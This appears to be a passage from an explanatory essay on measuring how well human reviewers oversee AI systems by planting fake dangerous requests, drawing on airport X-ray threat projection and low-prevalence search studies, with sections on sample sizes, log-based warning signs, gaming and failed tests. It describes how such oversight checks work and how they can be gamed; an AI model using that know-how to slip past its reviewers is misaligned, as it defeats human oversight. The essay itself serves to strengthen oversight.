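Airport security has the most established version of this test. Guns and bombs are so rare in luggage that, without tests, many screeners would get almost no feedback on whether they can spot one. A system called threat image projection therefore adds a stored X-ray image of a threat to the scan of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots the threat then sees a message saying it was a test.

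Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that screeners usually catch about 80% to 90% of projected threat images. Screeners at the European airport they studied caught 88%. Under an EU rule, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before they can screen bags again.

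The researchers asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 of the images. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic because the threat was at an odd angle, seemed to pass through another object, or was somewhere no attacker would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the threat lay among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was inside a bag.

An image that looks wrong is probably easier to catch, so Riz à Porta and colleagues think the scores overstate how well screeners would detect real threats. The gap could be large, since *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners, although that figure comes from a different source and isn't directly comparable. The scores are more useful for comparing screeners with one another, since those who do well on the projected images also do better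 on a certification test.

Planted commands could have the same fault. If every fake request names a folder that doesn't exist in the project, programmers will learn to check whether the folder exists instead of whether the command is dangerous.

### Can the test itself improve attention?

Planting errors makes them more common, and people find more of what they expect to see. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Planting targets might reverse some of that increase.

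Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this with 102 students who searched for a T among shapes like an L. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 ordinary displays. In one version, they mixed in 50 displays that all contained a T and showed the students where it was after they answered. With these added displays, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

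Later experiments in the series suggest that the extra targets helped by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone didn't explain the benefit. When students looked for both T and O, they improved most on the letter that the researchers planted most often. If the same holds for commands, a company that plants only file deletions will make its programmers better at spotting deletions but little better at spotting leaks of private data.

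Other results are less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. *Individual differences* reports that one group of researchers tried seven remedies for missed rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues planted a target in one display out of six, far more than most employers would accept.

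*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which people who got feedback on every image became more reluctant to report a target, probably because the feedback kept reminding them how rare targets were. A company should therefore tell programmers when they miss a planted request, but perhaps not every time they correctly approve a harmless one.

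If planting errors makes people more alert, the catch rate shows how well overseers do while they are being tested. A company that tests for a month and then stops should expect its programmers to catch fewer real errors afterwards.

### How many errors to plant

Suppose the company plants 20 errors and its programmers catch 14, or 70%. With so few, chance matters a lot, and the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 86%. The programmers could be missing half of the dangerous requests or only one in seven. If the catch rate stayed at 70%, more errors would narrow the range:

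| Errors planted | Errors caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 48% to 86% |
| 80 | 56 | 59% to 79% |
| 320 | 224 | 65% to 75% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many errors, so 60 more would give the company an answer to within about ten percentage points.

Whether it needs them depends on the decision. With the costs assumed earlier, asking a person could be cheaper than an automatic block only if the person caught more than about 15% of harmful actions. Fourteen catches out of 20 are enough to show that the person does. But 20 planted errors a quarter would be far too few to detect a decline. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 70% to 50%, the company would need over 90 planted errors in each period, or over 350 for a fall to 60%.

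Planting more errors makes the measurement more precise, but it also makes dangerous requests more common than they normally are. The shortlist of 1,000 requests contains about 60 real dangers, or 6%. With 80 planted errors, 13% of the requests would be dangerous, and with 320, 29%. At 29%, the programmers would be working under conditions like those of the experiments in which people expected trouble. This distortion is a bigger worry than the time, because if reviewing a request takes two minutes, 80 extra ones would take less than three hours a year.

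The total is a poor measure of how well any one person catches errors. If 20 programmers each get four planted errors, one who catches 70% of errors on average will catch all four about 24% of the time, while another who is just as good may catch only one or two. Anthropic's study had the same limit because each tester got only one planted command.

### Signs that are easier to collect

Most organisations already log what overseers do, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest several warning signs to look for in those logs. Checking for these signs takes little effort, but each can also appear when oversight is working.

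The **override rate** is the share of outputs that a reviewer rejects. Like the approval rate, it mixes the quality of the system with the quality of the reviewer:

override rate = *bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*.

In the original DocBot example, the override rate is 15%. Suppose it falls to 12% a year later. DocBot may have improved, so that only 4 plans in 100 are wrong and the doctor still catches 60% of them. Or DocBot may be no better, and the doctor now catches only 30% of its wrong plans. If the false alarm rate stays at 10%, either change would produce the 12% rate. In the first case, fewer than two wrong plans in 100 get through, and in the second, seven do. Planting 20 errors would probably show which had happened, because the doctor would catch about 12 in the first case and 6 in the second.

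Review time is more useful for detecting bad reviews than for confirming good ones. Nobody can read a 200-line change in two seconds, but a reviewer who spends ten minutes on it may be confused or away from their desk. A gradual fall in review time can also mean that reviewers have learned where to look. Comparing review time with the complexity of the work is more informative than looking at the average time.

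**Requests for evidence** should become more common as the stakes rise, and Mitchell and colleagues think a reviewer who stops asking questions has probably stopped reviewing. But a reviewer may also ask less because the display has improved or because they already know the answer. Once staff know that the company counts these requests, they can raise the count by opening the log without reading it.

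**Later audits** are the best of these measures because they examine real decisions and can find kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. If programmers missed 30 of the 60 dangers on the shortlist, a random sample of 100 requests they approved would contain about three of the missed dangers. The auditor could use those three as models for the next set of planted errors. But an auditor may have the same blind spots as the reviewer, and may also be anchored by the original approval, so the company should hide that decision from the auditor. It also must not audit only the cases that drew complaints.

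### Surveillance and gaming

All of these methods mean watching people at work. Mitchell and colleagues concede that an employer who collects this data to support oversight can later use it to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to raise it.

Programmers who could lose pay over a missed test can protect themselves by refusing anything unusual, warning each other about the latest fake command, or learning what fake commands look like. An employer can limit this by scoring false alarms along with catches, replacing the planted errors often, and reporting results for the team as a whole. Team results also make sense because four planted errors are too few to rank anyone fairly. But a team average may hide one person who needs help. Airports accept individual scores because screeners see many more projected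 images, and because a missed bomb could kill everyone on board.

Employers can game the test too. A company that wants to keep its system running could plant only obvious errors and report a high catch rate. Somebody with no stake in the result should choose the errors, and the company should publish examples of them along with the catch rate.

The temptation will grow if regulators start to ask for evidence. Langer and colleagues expect compliance tests under the EU's AI Act to fall somewhere between checklists and experiments with real overseers. A checklist might cover whether there is a stop button and whether staff have been trained. It's cheap, but an organisation could tick every box while its reviewers caught almost nothing. An experiment shows what overseers detect, but it needs specialists, its results may not apply elsewhere, and it may have to be repeated after each update or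 change of staff.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for instance by running an experiment when the checklist gives an unclear result. But a checklist can also give a clear result that is wrong. It would be safer to choose which systems need an experiment based on the harm they could cause, and to test oversight with planted errors between experiments.

### After a failed test

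The pattern of misses shows where to start.

| Who missed what | Likely problem | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Most people, late in a session | Tired reviewers | Workload, breaks or length of shifts |
| Most people, one kind of error | The screen hides the sign, or nobody has learned to recognise it | Interface or training |
| Most people, on single commands but not on plans | Too many small decisions | Review points: fewer commands, more plans |
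| Rested and trained people, on errors of every kind | A job that people can't do in the time they have | The system's permissions, or whether to use it |

Mitchell and colleagues would use missed canaries to trigger a break, rotation or retraining. These responses make sense for the first two patterns but would waste time in the last. After any change, the company should test again with new errors, since its programmers will remember the old ones.

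If the changes don't work, the organisation can restrict what the system does. In Gaube and colleagues' example about reading scans, a hospital committee limits an AI tool to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and reports the problem to the vendor. A software company could remove its agent's access to live databases, so that a missed error would damage only a test copy.

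The remaining decision depends on the three-way comparison. If the reviewer and the system do the least harm together, the reviewer should stay. If the system does the least harm alone, the organisation can drop routine review, though people may still need a right of appeal. If people do the least harm alone, there is no safety case for using the system. If even the least harmful option does too much harm, the organisation shouldn't deploy the system, regardless of what it has already spent.

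An organisation should decide what counts as too harmful before the test. Langer and colleagues warn that, without clear standards, an organisation can defend almost any form of oversight after the fact as the best one possible. If a company has agreed in writing to withdraw its agent if reviewers catch fewer than half of the planted errors, it will find a result of 40% harder to explain away.
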